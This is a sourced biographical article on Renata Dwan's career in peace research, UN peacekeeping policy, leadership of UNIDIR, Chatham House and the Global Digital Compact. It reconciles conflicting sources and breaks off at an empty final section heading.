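# Renata Dwan: career in peace research, UN peacekeeping, disarmament and digital governance

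## How did Renata Dwan get from an Oxford doctorate to UN peacekeeping policy?

Renata Dwan, born in 1969, is an Irish specialist in international security. She has spent most of her career on peace operations, the military or civilian missions that the UN and other organisations send to help end a conflict or maintain a settlement. She started in policy research in Budapest and Stockholm, joined the UN in 2005, and by 2016 was running the office that writes guidance for its peacekeepers. She then directed the UN's disarmament research institute, and later worked at Chatham House in London and on the Global Digital Compact, a non-binding agreement on digital cooperation and AI governance that UN member states adopted in 2024.

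Dwan's published biographies agree on the outline of her career but differ on details. The United Nations notice of her appointment in 2018 as director of the disarmament institute is the most reliable source for her titles. An interview she gave her old department, the University of Oxford's *Life After DPIR*, is the best source for the sequence of her career. Some dates come from a recorded conversation, the University of Oxford's *United Nations Peacekeeping Operations* (2024), and one comes from Security Council Report's *Meeting on the Policy Framework on Intelligence in UN Peacekeeping Operations* (2016). Chatham House's *Renata Dwan Joins as Deputy Director and Senior Executive Officer*, the Doha Forum speaker page *Dr. Renata Dwan*, and *Renata Dwan*, a profile from New York University's Center on International Cooperation, cover her later posts.

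| Years | Title | Body, and what it does | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1997–1999 | Deputy Director, European Security Programme | EastWest Institute, Budapest: a policy institute working on relations across the former cold war divide | United Nations |
| 1999–2005 | Head, Programme on Armed Conflict and Conflict Management | Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI): independent research on conflict, arms and disarmament | United Nations |
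| From 2002, almost two years | Special Adviser (on secondment) | Secretariat of the Council of the EU: staff serving the member governments | United Nations; University of Oxford |
| 2004 | Member, Task Force on a Human Security Doctrine for Europe | Advisory group to the EU's foreign policy chief | United Nations |
| No dates | Chief of Development Coherence | UN Assistance Mission in Afghanistan: a civilian political mission | University of Oxford (2024) |
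| About May–August 2012 | Special Assistant and Chief of Staff | UN Supervision Mission in Syria: ceasefire observers | United Nations; University of Oxford (2024) |
| No dates | Team Leader, Integrated Operational Teams for Asia and Mali | UN Department of Peacekeeping Operations: ran the missions from New York | United Nations |
| No dates | Head, Secretary-General's Initiative on Peace Operations | Executive Office of the Secretary-General: his own staff | United Nations |
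| By July 2016, to about early 2018 | Chief of Policy and Best Practices | UN Departments of Peacekeeping Operations and Field Support: the second supplied the missions | United Nations; Security Council Report |
| March 2018–2020 | Director | UN Institute for Disarmament Research (UNIDIR), Geneva: an autonomous research body within the UN | University of Oxford; Center on International Cooperation |
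| November 2020–2022 | Deputy Director and Senior Executive Officer | Chatham House (Royal Institute of International Affairs): policy research | Chatham House; University of Oxford (2024) |
| After 2022 | Senior Consulting Fellow | Chatham House | University of Oxford (2024) |
| 2024 | Special Adviser | Office of the UN Secretary-General's Envoy on Technology: digital and AI policy | Doha Forum |
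| No dates | Non-Resident Fellow | Center on International Cooperation, New York University: research on multilateral policy | Center on International Cooperation |

Dwan's career is least well documented from 2005 to 2016. The UN notice gives no years for any of her UN posts before UNIDIR and omits the Afghanistan post. Her title in Afghanistan comes from the Oxford interviewer's introduction in 2024, but Dwan spoke of her time in the country in the same conversation, so the posting itself is reasonably certain. She has also listed Haiti and the Democratic Republic of the Congo among the places where she worked in the field, without naming a post in either.

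### Oxford, Budapest and Stockholm

Dwan took her first degree, in philosophy, politics and economics (PPE), at St Hugh's College, Oxford. She then took an MPhil in international relations at St Antony's and a doctorate in the same subject, which she finished in 1997. Anne Deighton supervised her thesis on French-American relations, and the research took Dwan often to Paris and to Princeton as a Fulbright scholar. She also held the Hedley Bull Junior Research Fellowship at St Anne's. The Doha Forum page lists all three degrees as international relations, but the University of Oxford interview is the better authority because it specifies PPE and comes from the department that taught her.

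Dwan went from Oxford to the EastWest Institute in Budapest. Her early books were a collection on cooperation between neighbouring states in Europe's new borderlands (1999) and another, edited with Oleksandr Pavliuk, on the former Soviet states (2000). By then she had moved to SIPRI, where she studied how armed conflicts are handled.

The UN notice lists her as head of SIPRI's Programme on Armed Conflict and Conflict Management for the whole of 1999–2005, but the author note in a 2002 SIPRI book lists her as leader of the "Project on Conflict Prevention, Management and Resolution". Most likely, SIPRI renamed or enlarged the unit after 2002, and the UN used the last title for the whole period. The official biographies don't give a date for any such change.

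### When foreign police enforce the law

Dwan led a SIPRI project on international policing from autumn 2000 to spring 2002. Some of the findings appeared in *Executive Policing* (Dwan, 2002), a volume of essays that she edited, introduced and concluded. In it, she asked what happens when foreign officers stop advising a local police force and do the policing themselves.

In the book, "executive policing" means law enforcement by international police within a particular territory. They have this power because the UN has taken over sovereign authority in all or part of a state. In practice, they work under a transitional administration, a UN mission that governs temporarily. In 2002 there were two examples, Kosovo and East Timor, both dating from 1999.

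Earlier UN police had a much smaller job. In Namibia in 1989, 1,500 of them watched local officers at work, paying particular attention to human rights. Later missions added advice and training, and by 1995 the peacekeeping department had an acronym for the job, SMART (supporting human rights, monitoring, advising, reporting and training). Dwan complained that the department kept applying this formula to very different countries without much fresh thought. Its police unit was small and under pressure, and it tended to choose the senior officers for a new mission from the previous one.

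UN missions had already begun to depart from the formula in practice. In Cambodia in the early 1990s, the UN had 3,600 police but no responsibility for law and order, on the assumption that the local parties would cooperate. When local police showed little interest in curbing political violence before the elections, UN officers ended up guarding polling stations, and the mission created a special prosecutor so that they could arrest suspects. Foreign police in Haiti and Somalia also gradually took on enforcement.

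Dwan thought most of this had achieved little. Officers could arrest a person suspected of human rights abuses, but without reform of the courts and prisons the arrest often led nowhere. Monitoring alone was hardly better, since in El Salvador and Guatemala the international police could only cajole. Among the cases of partial policing, only Eastern Slavonia, a part of Croatia where the UN had wide powers, produced lasting results. Some people concluded that the UN must hold full authority over law and order before it can make lasting changes to them, a view Dwan reported but did not fully endorse.

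Officers with full authority have a lot to do, though: they are responsible for traffic offences, criminal investigations and riot control, and must also recruit and train their replacements. They work armed in an unstable country they may hardly know, where nobody may be sure which laws apply. In her chapter of the book, Colette Rausch, who had worked in Kosovo, pointed out that the Security Council's mandates required the police to maintain law and order but gave no substantive guidance on how to do it. Eric Scheye, a former UN police planner, found that East Timor's draft police law took almost a year to pass, while Timorese officers were already using police powers. He also doubted that the country could pay for even the smallest force then planned, 2,400 officers.

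In her own conclusions, Dwan first criticized improvisation. She wrote that the speed of events in 1999 might explain the lack of planning at the start but could not excuse the same habits three years later. She saw merit in an idea from the Brahimi Report, the UN's 2000 review of its peace operations, for the UN to prepare model legal codes for temporary use in a crisis. She wanted police, soldiers, judges and human rights staff to work in joint teams, and local people to take an active part.

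She also wanted clear priorities, and openly acknowledged their drawbacks. A force that concentrates on public order and neglects public outreach can lose the local support it needs to be legitimate. One built around counter-terrorism may fail to protect innocent citizens and civil liberties. Dividing the work into phases helps somewhat, but phases overlap and missions suffer setbacks. For example, the number of police cadets may rise sharply while the share of solved crimes stays flat. Her argument drew on Scheye's point that reforming a police force changes who has power in a society, which makes it political work that training alone cannot accomplish.

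Dwan wrote that executive policing was "here to stay", and a page later that nobody was likely to start another such operation soon. These statements are consistent if the first is about influence, since she expected the missions in Kosovo and East Timor to change the work of UN police elsewhere, including in places where they would have no power of arrest. The second forecast has held up well, as SIPRI still describes executive mandates as exceptional. The first is harder to test. SIPRI's current list of police tasks, which includes protecting civilians and rebuilding institutions, is much wider than SMART, but many things besides the two missions could have widened it. Dwan also warned against drawing firm lessons from two recent cases, both small territories with broad international support for their autonomy or independence.

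### Planning the EU's first mission

When the book went to press, Dwan was on leave from SIPRI, advising the team planning an EU police mission in Bosnia and Herzegovina. The Chatham House announcement lists the EU job, along with the EastWest Institute, among the posts she held before SIPRI. However, she took the EU job while at SIPRI: the 2002 author note describes her as on leave, and in the University of Oxford interview she described a secondment that grew out of her policing research. The end date is less certain. The 2002 note covers only that year, but Dwan said the secondment lasted "almost two years", which would take her well into the mission's first year of operation.

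The mission replaced a UN police operation and was the EU's first attempt at crisis management on the ground. Cronin (2002) reported in May that a planning team was about to leave for Sarajevo and that about 470 officers were due to start work on 1 January 2003. Javier Solana, then the EU's foreign policy chief, wanted sustainable policing under Bosnian ownership and expected the job to be done by the end of 2005 (UN News, 2002), but the mission lasted until 2012. Dwan's book had warned that this kind of work takes a long time. In 2024, she recalled that the planners had been very confident that Europeans would do better than the UN, because they knew the country and had the money and training. The EU then ran into many of the same questions about impartiality, trust and how to bring about change.

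Solana also received the report of the next European group Dwan worked with, the Study Group on Europe's Security Capabilities, which the UN notice calls a "Task Force". The report, *A human security doctrine for Europe* (Albrecht, Chinkin and colleagues, 2004), has thirteen authors, including Dwan. Mary Kaldor, a scholar of war and security, convened the group, which presented the report in Barcelona on 15 September 2004, according to the Spanish text, *Una doctrina de seguridad humana para Europa* (Albrecht, Chinkin and colleagues, 2004). The group proposed that Europe put the safety of individuals before that of states, and build a joint force of soldiers, police and civilians to uphold law rather than fight wars. Dwan wrote a supporting study on civilian tasks in EU operations, a subject close to her work on Bosnia. Her share of the doctrine itself can't be identified because the group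 wrote it collectively.

### Syria, Mali and the view from headquarters

According to the UN notice, Dwan led UN-wide work on security sector reform (the rebuilding of police, armies and related institutions) and on peacekeeping partnerships. Her main comment about Afghanistan has been that the UN spent too much time negotiating with other foreigners and too little talking to Afghans.

The Security Council created the UN supervision mission in Syria on 21 April 2012 to monitor a ceasefire, with up to 300 unarmed military observers for an initial 90 days, according to UN Peacekeeping's *UNSMIS Background*. The fighting got worse. The observers stopped patrolling in mid-June and the UN closed the mission in August, as Inter Press Service's *U.N. to Close Syria Observer Mission* (2012) reported. Dwan dates her arrival to about May, so the observers were not patrolling for most of her time there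 as special assistant and chief of staff.

In 2024 she recalled that the mission had to write to the Security Council every two weeks, and that she and her colleagues tried to use those cables to draw attention to slower pressures such as rapid urbanisation and the loss of rural subsidies. UN development and humanitarian staff had seen trouble coming since about 2010, but the Council, divided between Russia and the United States, had little interest. She says the experience of those years pushed the UN to pool analysis across its departments.

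An integrated operational team is a group of military, police and civilian staff at UN headquarters in New York who support a mission in the field. Dwan led the teams for Asia and for Mali. She has said almost nothing in public about the Asia team but a good deal about Mali. The Mali mission began in 2013 and, in her account, split the UN from the outset. Many colleagues thought there was no peace to keep and wanted a smaller political mission that could seek a negotiated settlement. The dispute was partly about which department would be in charge, but mostly about whether peacekeepers should help a government defeat its armed enemies.

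She also had to defend the mission's budget. By her account, a construction item of over 9 million passed without question, while a request for a driver and one officer to protect civilians, with a focus on children, nearly blocked the whole budget. More broadly, she criticized "cookie cut" missions that had much the same mix of units whatever the country. She had made nearly the same complaint about SMART in 2002, as an outsider.

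### The initiative and the policy office

The meaning of her next title, Head of the Secretary-General's Initiative on Peace Operations, has to be pieced together. In October 2014 Secretary-General Ban Ki-moon appointed a High-level Independent Panel on Peace Operations (HIPPO), which reported in June 2015. The UN Secretariat spent that summer on the response, according to Van der Lijn's *A year of reviews*, and Ban issued it in September as a plan for carrying out the panel's advice (United Nations, 2015). Eugene Chen, writing as casquebleu (2025), recalled in *Lessons from HIPPO, ten years on* that a team in Ban's executive office, with members from across the Secretariat, drafted the response so that the departments concerned would not be writing about themselves.

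Dwan very probably headed or managed that team, since her post was in the same office and covered the same subject, and the dates fit. But neither Chen nor van der Lijn names her. According to a 2015 United Nations University commentary, Louise Fréchette, a former deputy secretary-general, was leading the team that would prepare the plan. The two may have split the work, with Fréchette as the senior figure and Dwan managing it day to day, but this is a guess. The September report is best attributed to the Secretariat, though Dwan probably contributed to it without credit.

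Its effects were modest. The International Peace Institute (2016) noted that a year after the panel made its 166 recommendations, the UN had published no formal account of progress. *Considerations for the Review on the Future of All Forms of UN* (2025) suggests one reason is that the plan arrived late in Ban's term and his successor, António Guterres, had his own reforms. Dwan still advocates one of the panel's ideas, planning missions in two stages. A mission would deploy quickly with a basic mandate, then return to the Council after two or three months with a fuller plan.

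By July 2016 she was Chief of Policy and Best Practices. The Peacekeeping Resource Hub's *Policy and Best Practices Service* describes her service's work as looking for emerging problems, seeking agreement on them and writing guidance on subjects from child protection to human rights. Most of that output carries no individual's name. Dwan has described going to Lebanon in 2017 to review the mission there, after the new Trump administration pressed for savings. She found that the American irritation came partly from a mission magazine with pictures of Italian soldiers making pizza with local people. She thought arguments about such details kept people from asking whether missions were working.

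Dwan's own contribution is clearest in the UN's policy on peacekeeping intelligence. Many governments had long disliked the word "intelligence" in a UN setting because it suggested spying on the host country or its neighbours. The lack of it became dangerous in Mali, where attackers killed 174 peacekeepers in ten years, according to UN Peacekeeping. In July 2016 Dwan was due to brief the Security Council's working group on peacekeeping about a framework for intelligence, and the UN issued its first policy in May 2017. She said in 2024 that she had worked on the policy, and that its supporters won over the states that supply troops by telling them their own soldiers were dying, after the argument about protecting civilians had persuaded few of them.

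According to the International Peace Institute's *Finding the UN Way* (2020), the policy allowed missions to gather and analyse information but ruled out clandestine methods and the use of material that a state had classified. Some member states still had concerns, and the UN revised the policy in 2019. By then Dwan was running UNIDIR in Geneva.

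## What did she do as director of UNIDIR?

Dwan ran UNIDIR from March 2018 until November 2020, when she left for Chatham House. The institute studies weapons of all kinds and ways to limit them. It briefs diplomats and brings them together, but it doesn't negotiate treaties. The UN General Assembly created it in 1980, after France argued that all countries should have equal access to expertise on disarmament.

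### Trustees, donors and the director

UNIDIR answers to a board of trustees. The UN Secretary-General chooses the board's members from all regions. They serve in a personal capacity and also form his Advisory Board on Disarmament Matters. According to UNIDIR's *Disarmament Orientation Course, August 2020* (2020), a briefing for diplomats, the board meets twice a year and governs the institute's activities and finances.

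Most of UNIDIR's money comes from voluntary contributions by governments. The UN's regular budget adds a small grant, called a subvention. The institute's statute caps this grant at half of its assured voluntary income, but in practice it is far smaller. Dwan's first report to the General Assembly, UNIDIR's *United Nations Institute for Disarmament Research* (2018), put it at 9 per cent of income in 2017, enough to pay for the director.

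The director proposes the research agenda, oversees the research, raises funds and reports to the General Assembly each year. Donors considerably limit what the institute can research, because the director usually has to find a government willing to pay for a proposed project. In 2017, donors reserved 82 per cent of the institute's money for specific projects.

Dwan inherited an organisation that had only five staff at the end of 2017: the director, a deputy, a chief of research, a budget officer and an assistant. The other researchers worked on UN consultancy contracts and had no authority to supervise staff. Nobody had worked full time on communications since the late 1990s.

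### Reform and growth

When Dwan arrived, outside consultants were already reviewing the institute's funding and organisation for an independent assessment that the General Assembly had requested in 2015. Then, in May 2018, Secretary-General António Guterres launched an Agenda for Disarmament with 40 proposed actions and asked UNIDIR to take forward more than ten of them. The assessment and the agenda gave Dwan a mandate for change.

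The trustees endorsed her three-year research agenda in June 2018 and a reform plan of 83 actions in January 2019. The main idea was to replace short, separate projects with multi-year programmes, so that the institute could keep specialists on a subject and donors could support the subject as a whole. Norway and the Netherlands signed three-year agreements in 2018. Dwan also hired a communications officer and moved researchers to more flexible contracts administered by the UN Office for Project Services. By April 2019 the institute had completed 64 per cent of the actions due that year and started another 20 per cent, according to UNIDIR's *United Nations Institute for Disarmament Research* (2019).

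The table combines figures from those two reports and from UNIDIR's *United Nations Institute for Disarmament Research* (2021), which covers 2020. Amounts are in US dollars.

| Year | Income | Spending | Publications | Events |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2017 | 3.18 million | 2.31 million | 40 (January 2017–May 2018) | 45 (same 17 months) |
| 2018 | 7.51 million | 3.14 million | More than 30 (June 2018–April 2019) | More than 57 (same 11 months) |
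| 2019 | 5.57 million (projected) | 4.63 million (projected) | 42 | About 32 |
| 2020 | 6.85 million | 6.09 million | 52 | 48 |

The income column is misleading for 2018 because that year's accounts included the whole value of the Norwegian and Dutch agreements, about $2.9 million of which was for 2020 and 2021. The 2020 figures instead count each instalment in the year it became available. Spending is a better guide, and it rose about 2.6 times between 2017 and 2020.

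Chatham House later credited Dwan with doubling the size of UNIDIR's research teams. She had made a similar claim in her introduction to *UNIDIR at 40*, a fortieth-anniversary booklet that gives the institute's size as 31 full-time personnel (UNIDIR, 2020). By the end of 2020 the number was 32, up from 28 a year earlier. The doubling is hard to verify because the 2018 report counts the institute's five staff but not its researchers on consultancy contracts.

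A doubling of the team is plausible, based on a rough check of spending on people. Salaries and payments to outside experts rose from about $1.7 million in 2017 to about $4.7 million in 2020. Some of the rise came from the new contracts, which cost more, so the number of people grew by less than the spending.

In the same introduction, Dwan wrote that the institute had "tripled our publications", but the official counts show that output roughly doubled. Forty publications in 17 months is about 28 a year, and the 2020 list has 52, slightly less than double. That list groups a series of ten country papers as one item, and counting them separately raises the total to 61, slightly more than double. She may also have been counting shorter pieces, which aren't on the list.

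Dwan had less success with the institute's basic funding. The subvention was $276,200 in 2020, slightly less than in 2017, and by then made up only 4 per cent of income. Donors still reserved about 84 per cent of their contributions for particular purposes. But in 2020 the General Assembly invited the Secretary-General to propose a larger subvention, and he proposed $645,600 for 2022. The institute also gained new donors, including Microsoft, which gave $250,000 in 2020 and had not been on the donor lists for 2017 or 2018.

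### The four programmes

The research agenda had four programmes: conventional arms, weapons of mass destruction, security and technology, and gender. UNIDIR had already grouped its projects under four headings in 2017, including weapons of mass destruction and conventional weapons. The larger changes were longer-term funding and a separate programme on gender.

Conventional arms was the largest programme, and much of its work took place far from Geneva. Researchers helped governments assess how well they controlled their own guns and ammunition, from import and storage to record-keeping, because badly guarded stocks often end up with armed groups. They did this in Burkina Faso, Liberia and Niger in Dwan's first year, and similar work in Somalia had begun in 2014. This programme was the closest to Dwan's earlier career, which included years on peace operations.

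The programme on weapons of mass destruction included work on verification. Inspectors usually check what a country declares, but disarmament also requires them to confirm that a place holds no nuclear weapons. *Evidence of Absence*, one of the institute's studies, proposed a model for doing so across a given territory. Another group of researchers worked on reducing the risk that anyone would use a nuclear weapon, including by accident or through misunderstanding. Their framework divided the risk into four areas and gave possible ways to address each. The United Nations' *Work of the Advisory Board on Disarmament Matters* (2019) records that the trustees called the framework a helpful tool for dialogue between governments, although they were praising an institute they oversaw.

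The gender programme began in August 2018, and its first task was to count who takes part in disarmament diplomacy. The institute found that women made up only about a third of diplomats accredited to arms control and disarmament conferences, and an average of a fifth in smaller, more specialised forums. As director, Dwan co-chaired a group with the ambassadors of Canada, Ireland and Namibia, later joined by the Philippines, that pressed for women's participation and for attention to how weapons affect women and men differently.

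Outside the four programmes, the institute launched a project in 2019 on a Middle East free of nuclear, chemical and biological weapons, with a European Union grant of $3.2 million over several years. The project collected more than 400 documents on past attempts, some never published. One aim was to give states in the region, which deeply mistrust one another on this subject, a shared account of those attempts.

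### AI, autonomous weapons and space

Dwan launched the security and technology programme in January 2019. It combined existing work on cyber security and on autonomous weapons, which can select and attack targets without further human action. UNIDIR had studied these weapons since 2013. Governments discuss them in Geneva under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty restricting arms that cause excessive injury or strike indiscriminately.

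Early in her term, the institute tried to bring more scientists into the diplomatic talks and wrote introductions to subjects such as algorithmic bias, a system's tendency to make systematic errors about some groups or situations. It also studied swarms, in which many drones or other robots coordinate with one another. Swarms make human control harder to define because one person can't direct every machine separately.

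In 2020 UNIDIR published three reports on AI and autonomy that it considered major. One was on swarms. *The Black Box, Unlocked* dealt with the predictability and understandability of military AI. These are separate problems, because an operator may know from long testing what a system will usually do without knowing why, and someone who understands its design may still fail to foresee how it will behave in unfamiliar conditions. *Modernizing Arms Control* went beyond weapons to consider AI in military decision-making, including software that may inform a commander's choices.

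UNIDIR's researchers did this work, and it may not reflect Dwan's own views. Dwan's role was to set up the programme and raise money for it. According to UNIDIR, governments often referred to the institute's research in the Geneva talks on autonomous weapons. That suggests diplomats found the research useful, but these references are weak evidence that it changed any government's position.

Dwan's position on technology is clearest in the reports she submitted as director, though her staff probably drafted much of the text. In 2018 she argued that new technologies were bringing companies and other non-state actors into arms control debates that governments had once largely kept to themselves. A year later she wrote that the failure to build new agreements for a world of many powers and actors was leading some people to doubt arms control as a whole. She responded by widening the discussion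 through the Innovations Dialogue, a yearly meeting the institute started for technologies that were not yet on any formal UN agenda. It was open to companies and researchers as well as states.

*UNIDIR at 40* says more bluntly, in an unsigned chapter, that innovation moves faster than many states can follow. The chapter identifies three difficulties: new means of warfare, the growing importance of expertise outside government, and arms control tools that may no longer fit. In her signed introduction, Dwan only asks how to harness technology while managing its risks.

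Her 2018 report likewise argued for including private companies in discussions about space security, because they were becoming more important in orbit. Under Dwan the institute also moved its space research into the programme on weapons of mass destruction and other strategic weapons. This makes sense because nuclear powers rely on satellites, and an attack on one could look like the start of a larger conflict. The institute's researchers favoured agreed rules of behaviour, and one of their papers proposed norms for testing anti-satellite weapons. Daniel Porras, then the institute's space security fellow, thought such norms could reduce the threat.

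### The nuclear risk claim

On 21 May 2019 Dwan, Porras and John Borrie, who led the programme on weapons of mass destruction, gave a breakfast briefing to journalists in Geneva. The subject was why arms control mattered, according to UN Geneva's *UNIDIR Press conference* (2019). Dwan's best-known statement as director came from this briefing, where she said that the risks of nuclear weapons being used were "higher now than at any time since World War Two".

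She gave several reasons, reported in Reuters' *Risk of nuclear war now highest since WW2*. Every nuclear-armed state was modernising its weapons, and competition between China and the United States was changing the conditions for arms control. Wars increasingly involved armed groups and private forces, which existing agreements had not been designed for, and new technologies were blurring the line between attack and defence. Disarmament talks had been stuck for two decades. Dwan thought the 2017 treaty banning nuclear weapons reflected both frustration with the stalled talks and a recognition of the danger. She also thought the Security Council was not giving the risk enough attention.

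Sam Dudin, a nuclear policy researcher at the Royal United Services Institute (RUSI), a defence research body in London, replied in RUSI's *Risk of Nuclear Weapons Use Still Lower Than During Cold War*. He agreed that the risk had risen in recent years but thought it had been higher at several points in the cold war: the Berlin crisis of 1958–1961, the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, the Sino-Soviet border conflict of 1969, the Yom Kippur War of 1973 and the NATO exercise Able Archer in 1983.

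Two of his examples come from the Cuban missile crisis. In one, an American U-2 aircraft strayed several hundred miles into Soviet airspace. Soviet fighters took off to intercept it, and American fighters carrying nuclear air-to-air missiles went to protect it. Only the president could authorise the missiles' use, but nothing physically prevented a pilot from firing one. In the other, American ships dropped practice depth charges to force a Soviet submarine, *B-59*, to surface. The submarine had been out of contact for two days and had missed the warning. Its captain thought war might have begun and ordered the crew to ready a nuclear torpedo, but his second-in-command, Vasili Arkhipov, talked him out of firing it.

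The 1969 conflict is less well known. Chinese soldiers killed Soviet border guards on a disputed river island in March, and more fighting followed. China didn't take Soviet nuclear threats seriously until August, when the head of the CIA told the press that Moscow had been asking other governments how they would react to a strike on China. By mid-October, Mao Zedong and the rest of the central leadership had left Beijing. On 18 October, two days before talks began, China put its small nuclear force on full alert.

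Dudin is right about the claim as Dwan worded it. "At any time" includes October 1962, and nothing Dwan described in 2019 compares with a captain preparing a nuclear torpedo under attack. She pointed to modernisation, weaker treaties and new technologies. These trends can make a crisis more likely or harder to control, but they don't show that an ordinary day in 2019 was more dangerous than the height of the Cuban crisis.

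Dudin's cases were moments of extreme danger, but a year without such a moment can still be riskier than most years of the cold war. He also pointed out that nobody had reported similar incidents recently. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because the Americans who dropped the depth charges didn't know that *B-59* carried a nuclear weapon, and the worst near misses may stay secret for decades. Neither Dwan nor Dudin estimated a probability, so their exchange doesn't show how the average risk in 2019 compared with that of earlier decades.

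*UNIDIR at 40*, published about 17 months later, has a more careful version of the claim. An unsigned chapter puts the risk of nuclear use higher than at almost any time "since the Cold War". This limits the comparison to the years after 1991, which makes the claim much easier to defend because nothing on Dudin's list contradicts it. The chapter isn't a reply to Dudin, and there is no sign of whether his criticism prompted the change.

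### The handover

Robin Geiss, an international lawyer, was leading UNIDIR by 2021, according to the On Think Tanks directory entry *United Nations Institute for Disarmament Research*. It is unclear who ran the institute after Dwan left. There was no obvious stand-in, because the post of deputy director had lapsed and the institute did not plan to restore it until 2021.

Geiss took over a larger institute, but its funding was less secure than its growth suggested. Its multi-year agreements ran only to the end of 2021, and in 2020 it had signed no new ones for its programmes. The institute expected the pandemic to reduce donations and planned to cover deficits of about $640,000 in 2021 and $890,000 in 2022 from earlier surpluses.

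## What did she do at Chatham House and on the Global Digital Compact?

Dwan became deputy director and senior executive officer of Chatham House on 16 November 2020. According to Chatham House, as deputy director she oversaw 12 research teams and encouraged them to work together, and as senior executive officer she helped the rest of the leadership make the institute run better.

Chatham House's staff and budget more than tripled during Robin Niblett's 15 years as director, according to its *Annual review 2021/22* (2022). The institute had no government subsidy and no large endowment, so it depended on members, donors and project funders. When Dwan arrived, the pandemic had closed the building and most staff were working from home.

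### Six themes for twelve teams

Dwan's first large task was to give the teams common priorities. In Chatham House's *Impact report 2020–21*, Niblett wrote that she had worked with the research programmes to choose six themes: sustainability, democracy, competition between the United States and China, multilateral cooperation, the UK's role in the world, and conflict. A year later he credited her with a new process for planning and budgeting research, and with leading the recruitment of two programme directors.

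Niblett was her boss and was writing for members and donors, so some praise was to be expected. Still, the next annual review used the same six themes with small changes of wording. It is harder to tell how much the themes changed what the teams studied. The first report to use them included a March 2020 paper on Libyan armed groups, published eight months before Dwan arrived.

According to her Doha Forum biography, she also oversaw the institute's digital initiatives. In those years Chatham House held discussions on regulating online platforms, trained officials in cyber policy and studied AI and other military technologies with the British Army. Its teams did this work, but through it Dwan kept up with digital policy between her time at UNIDIR and her work on the compact.

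She gave up the deputy directorship around mid-2022. The July 2022 annual review mentions her contribution "over the past 18 months" and says she would stay as a senior fellow. Later biographies call the post senior consulting fellow, but none gives the day she started.

### Aid when donors and governments fall out

Her most substantial publication from this period, *Aid strategies in ‘politically estranged’ settings* (Cliffe and Dwan, 2023), is about how donors can keep helping people in fragile or war-torn countries after relations with the national authorities have broken down. She wrote it with Sarah Cliffe, Betty Wainaina and Leah Zamore. Cliffe was executive director of New York University's Center on International Cooperation, which ran the project jointly with Chatham House.

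Donors had spent two decades developing methods for fragile states, such as building up public institutions and letting the country lead. Those methods depend on a government that donors are willing to work with. Afghanistan after the Taliban takeover of 2021 is an obvious example of a country without one.

The paper estimated that more than 49 per cent of people in fragile and conflict-affected states lived in estranged countries. The team counted a country as estranged in any year when it met at least one of several tests, such as having an international commission of inquiry investigate alleged human rights abuses there, and then added up the populations. Because one test was enough and a single populous country could change the total a lot, the figure doesn't mean that donors had broken off relations with half of all fragile states.

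The authors recommended funding and monitoring that donors could adjust as relations improved or worsened. Some proposals fitted within existing aid policies, but others required governments and international bodies to change those policies. In a press release reprinted by India Education Diary as *New York University Research States Donors Should Stay Engaged*, Dwan said the options balanced what donors owe their taxpayers against what they owe people in need, without supporting unlawful regimes.

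### Advising the Tech Envoy

On 14 February 2024, Dwan told the University of Oxford interviewer that she was consulting on international technology governance for the Office of the UN Secretary-General's Envoy on Technology. By 27 February, she was speaking for the office in public. On 11 December, CNN's *UN adviser on navigating the risks of AI* (2024) still gave her title as special adviser to the envoy.

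No official page gives a start or end date. Dwan can't have held that exact title after 2024, because the office became the UN Office for Digital and Emerging Technologies on 1 January 2025. A month later a different official, Doa, briefed the Internet Governance Forum, the yearly UN meeting on internet policy (Doa, 2025, *Statement from UN Office for Digital and Emerging Technologies*). This is weak evidence that Dwan had left, since Doa worked in Geneva and may just have been the nearest person.

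Dwan advised the envoy, Amandeep Singh Gill, rather than the Secretary-General directly. Gill had been India's ambassador to the Conference on Disarmament in Geneva until 2018, the year Dwan took over UNIDIR there. According to the UN's *About the Office for Digital and Emerging Technologies*, the envoy's job was to advise the UN's senior leaders on trends in technology, coordinate the digital work of UN bodies, and be the first point of contact for governments, companies and civil society.

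### How states made the compact

Guterres proposed the compact in *Our Common Agenda*, a report on the UN's future. The envoy's office collected ideas through a public consultation that closed on 30 April 2023, according to Digital Watch's *Global Digital Compact*.

The General Assembly was responsible for the formal process. In October 2022 its president appointed the ambassadors of Rwanda and Sweden as co-facilitators to lead the negotiations among member states. According to the United Nations' *Global Digital Compact*, governments and other interested groups took part in consultations from January to June 2023, including eight "deep dives" on subjects such as connectivity, data protection, human rights online and AI. Guterres made his own suggestions that May in a policy brief, the United Nations' *A Global Digital Compact* (2023). In September the co-facilitators circulated a letter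 on what they had heard, and in October Zambia's ambassador replaced Rwanda's.

Dwan explained the next steps for the Global Digital Compact to the Internet Governance Forum on 27 February 2024, in *Statement from Renata Dwan, Office of the UN Secretary-General’s Envoy on Technology* (2024). The co-facilitators had just circulated a two-page outline and wanted feedback on its structure. Governments could comment at a meeting that week, and everyone else could comment at another meeting the day after that. Written comments were due by 8 March. The co-facilitators planned to finish the first full text, the "zero draft", by the end of March and present it on 5 April.

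From then on only states negotiated. Companies, campaigners and academics could still speak at separate online sessions, which the co-facilitators held in April, May, June and August. A revised draft was out by the end of May, and states were due to begin negotiating it article by article the following week. World leaders adopted the compact in New York on 22 September 2024, as an annex to a longer agreement called the Pact for the Future.

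Much of Dwan's February briefing was about what the compact might mean for the forum. She reported strong support for an open and secure internet, and for keeping companies, engineers and civil society involved in governing it. Child safety and online violence against women had also come up often. She expected the zero draft to mention the forum's role, and suggested that the forum's December meeting could consider how to help carry out the compact's commitments. She said twice that states would first have to agree on a text.

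### What "led support" can mean

The Doha Forum biography says that Dwan "led support to the elaboration" of the compact. As an adviser in the envoy's office, she had no formal say over the text. The co-facilitators were responsible for the drafts, and governments decided what stayed in.

The office could bring people together, provide expertise and explain the text. On 7 March 2024, for example, it hosted a discussion on the digital economy. The head of the UN's trade and development body thanked the two ambassadors in her speech there for leading the consultations (Grynspan, 2024, *Advancing an inclusive digital economy*). Dwan was also scheduled to join a panel at a technology conference that year, after an interview with Gill (re:publica, 2024, *Who cares about international digital policy*).

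Her remarks in Geneva that May suggest she was close to the drafting. She spoke of the targets "we" had set and the priority "we" had given to certain subjects. But "we" could mean her office, the co-facilitators or the UN as a whole. She also seems to have joined late. The earliest evidence of her at the office is from February 2024, when the consultations had already settled most of the themes.

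"Led" most likely means that she ran the office's support for the co-facilitators while they drafted and states negotiated. The word comes only from the biography, and speakers usually supply their own biographies. The claim is still plausible, given her seniority and how readily she could explain the draft. As with the UN's 2015 plan for peace operations, nobody outside the process can tell which ideas were hers.

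### Implementation and money

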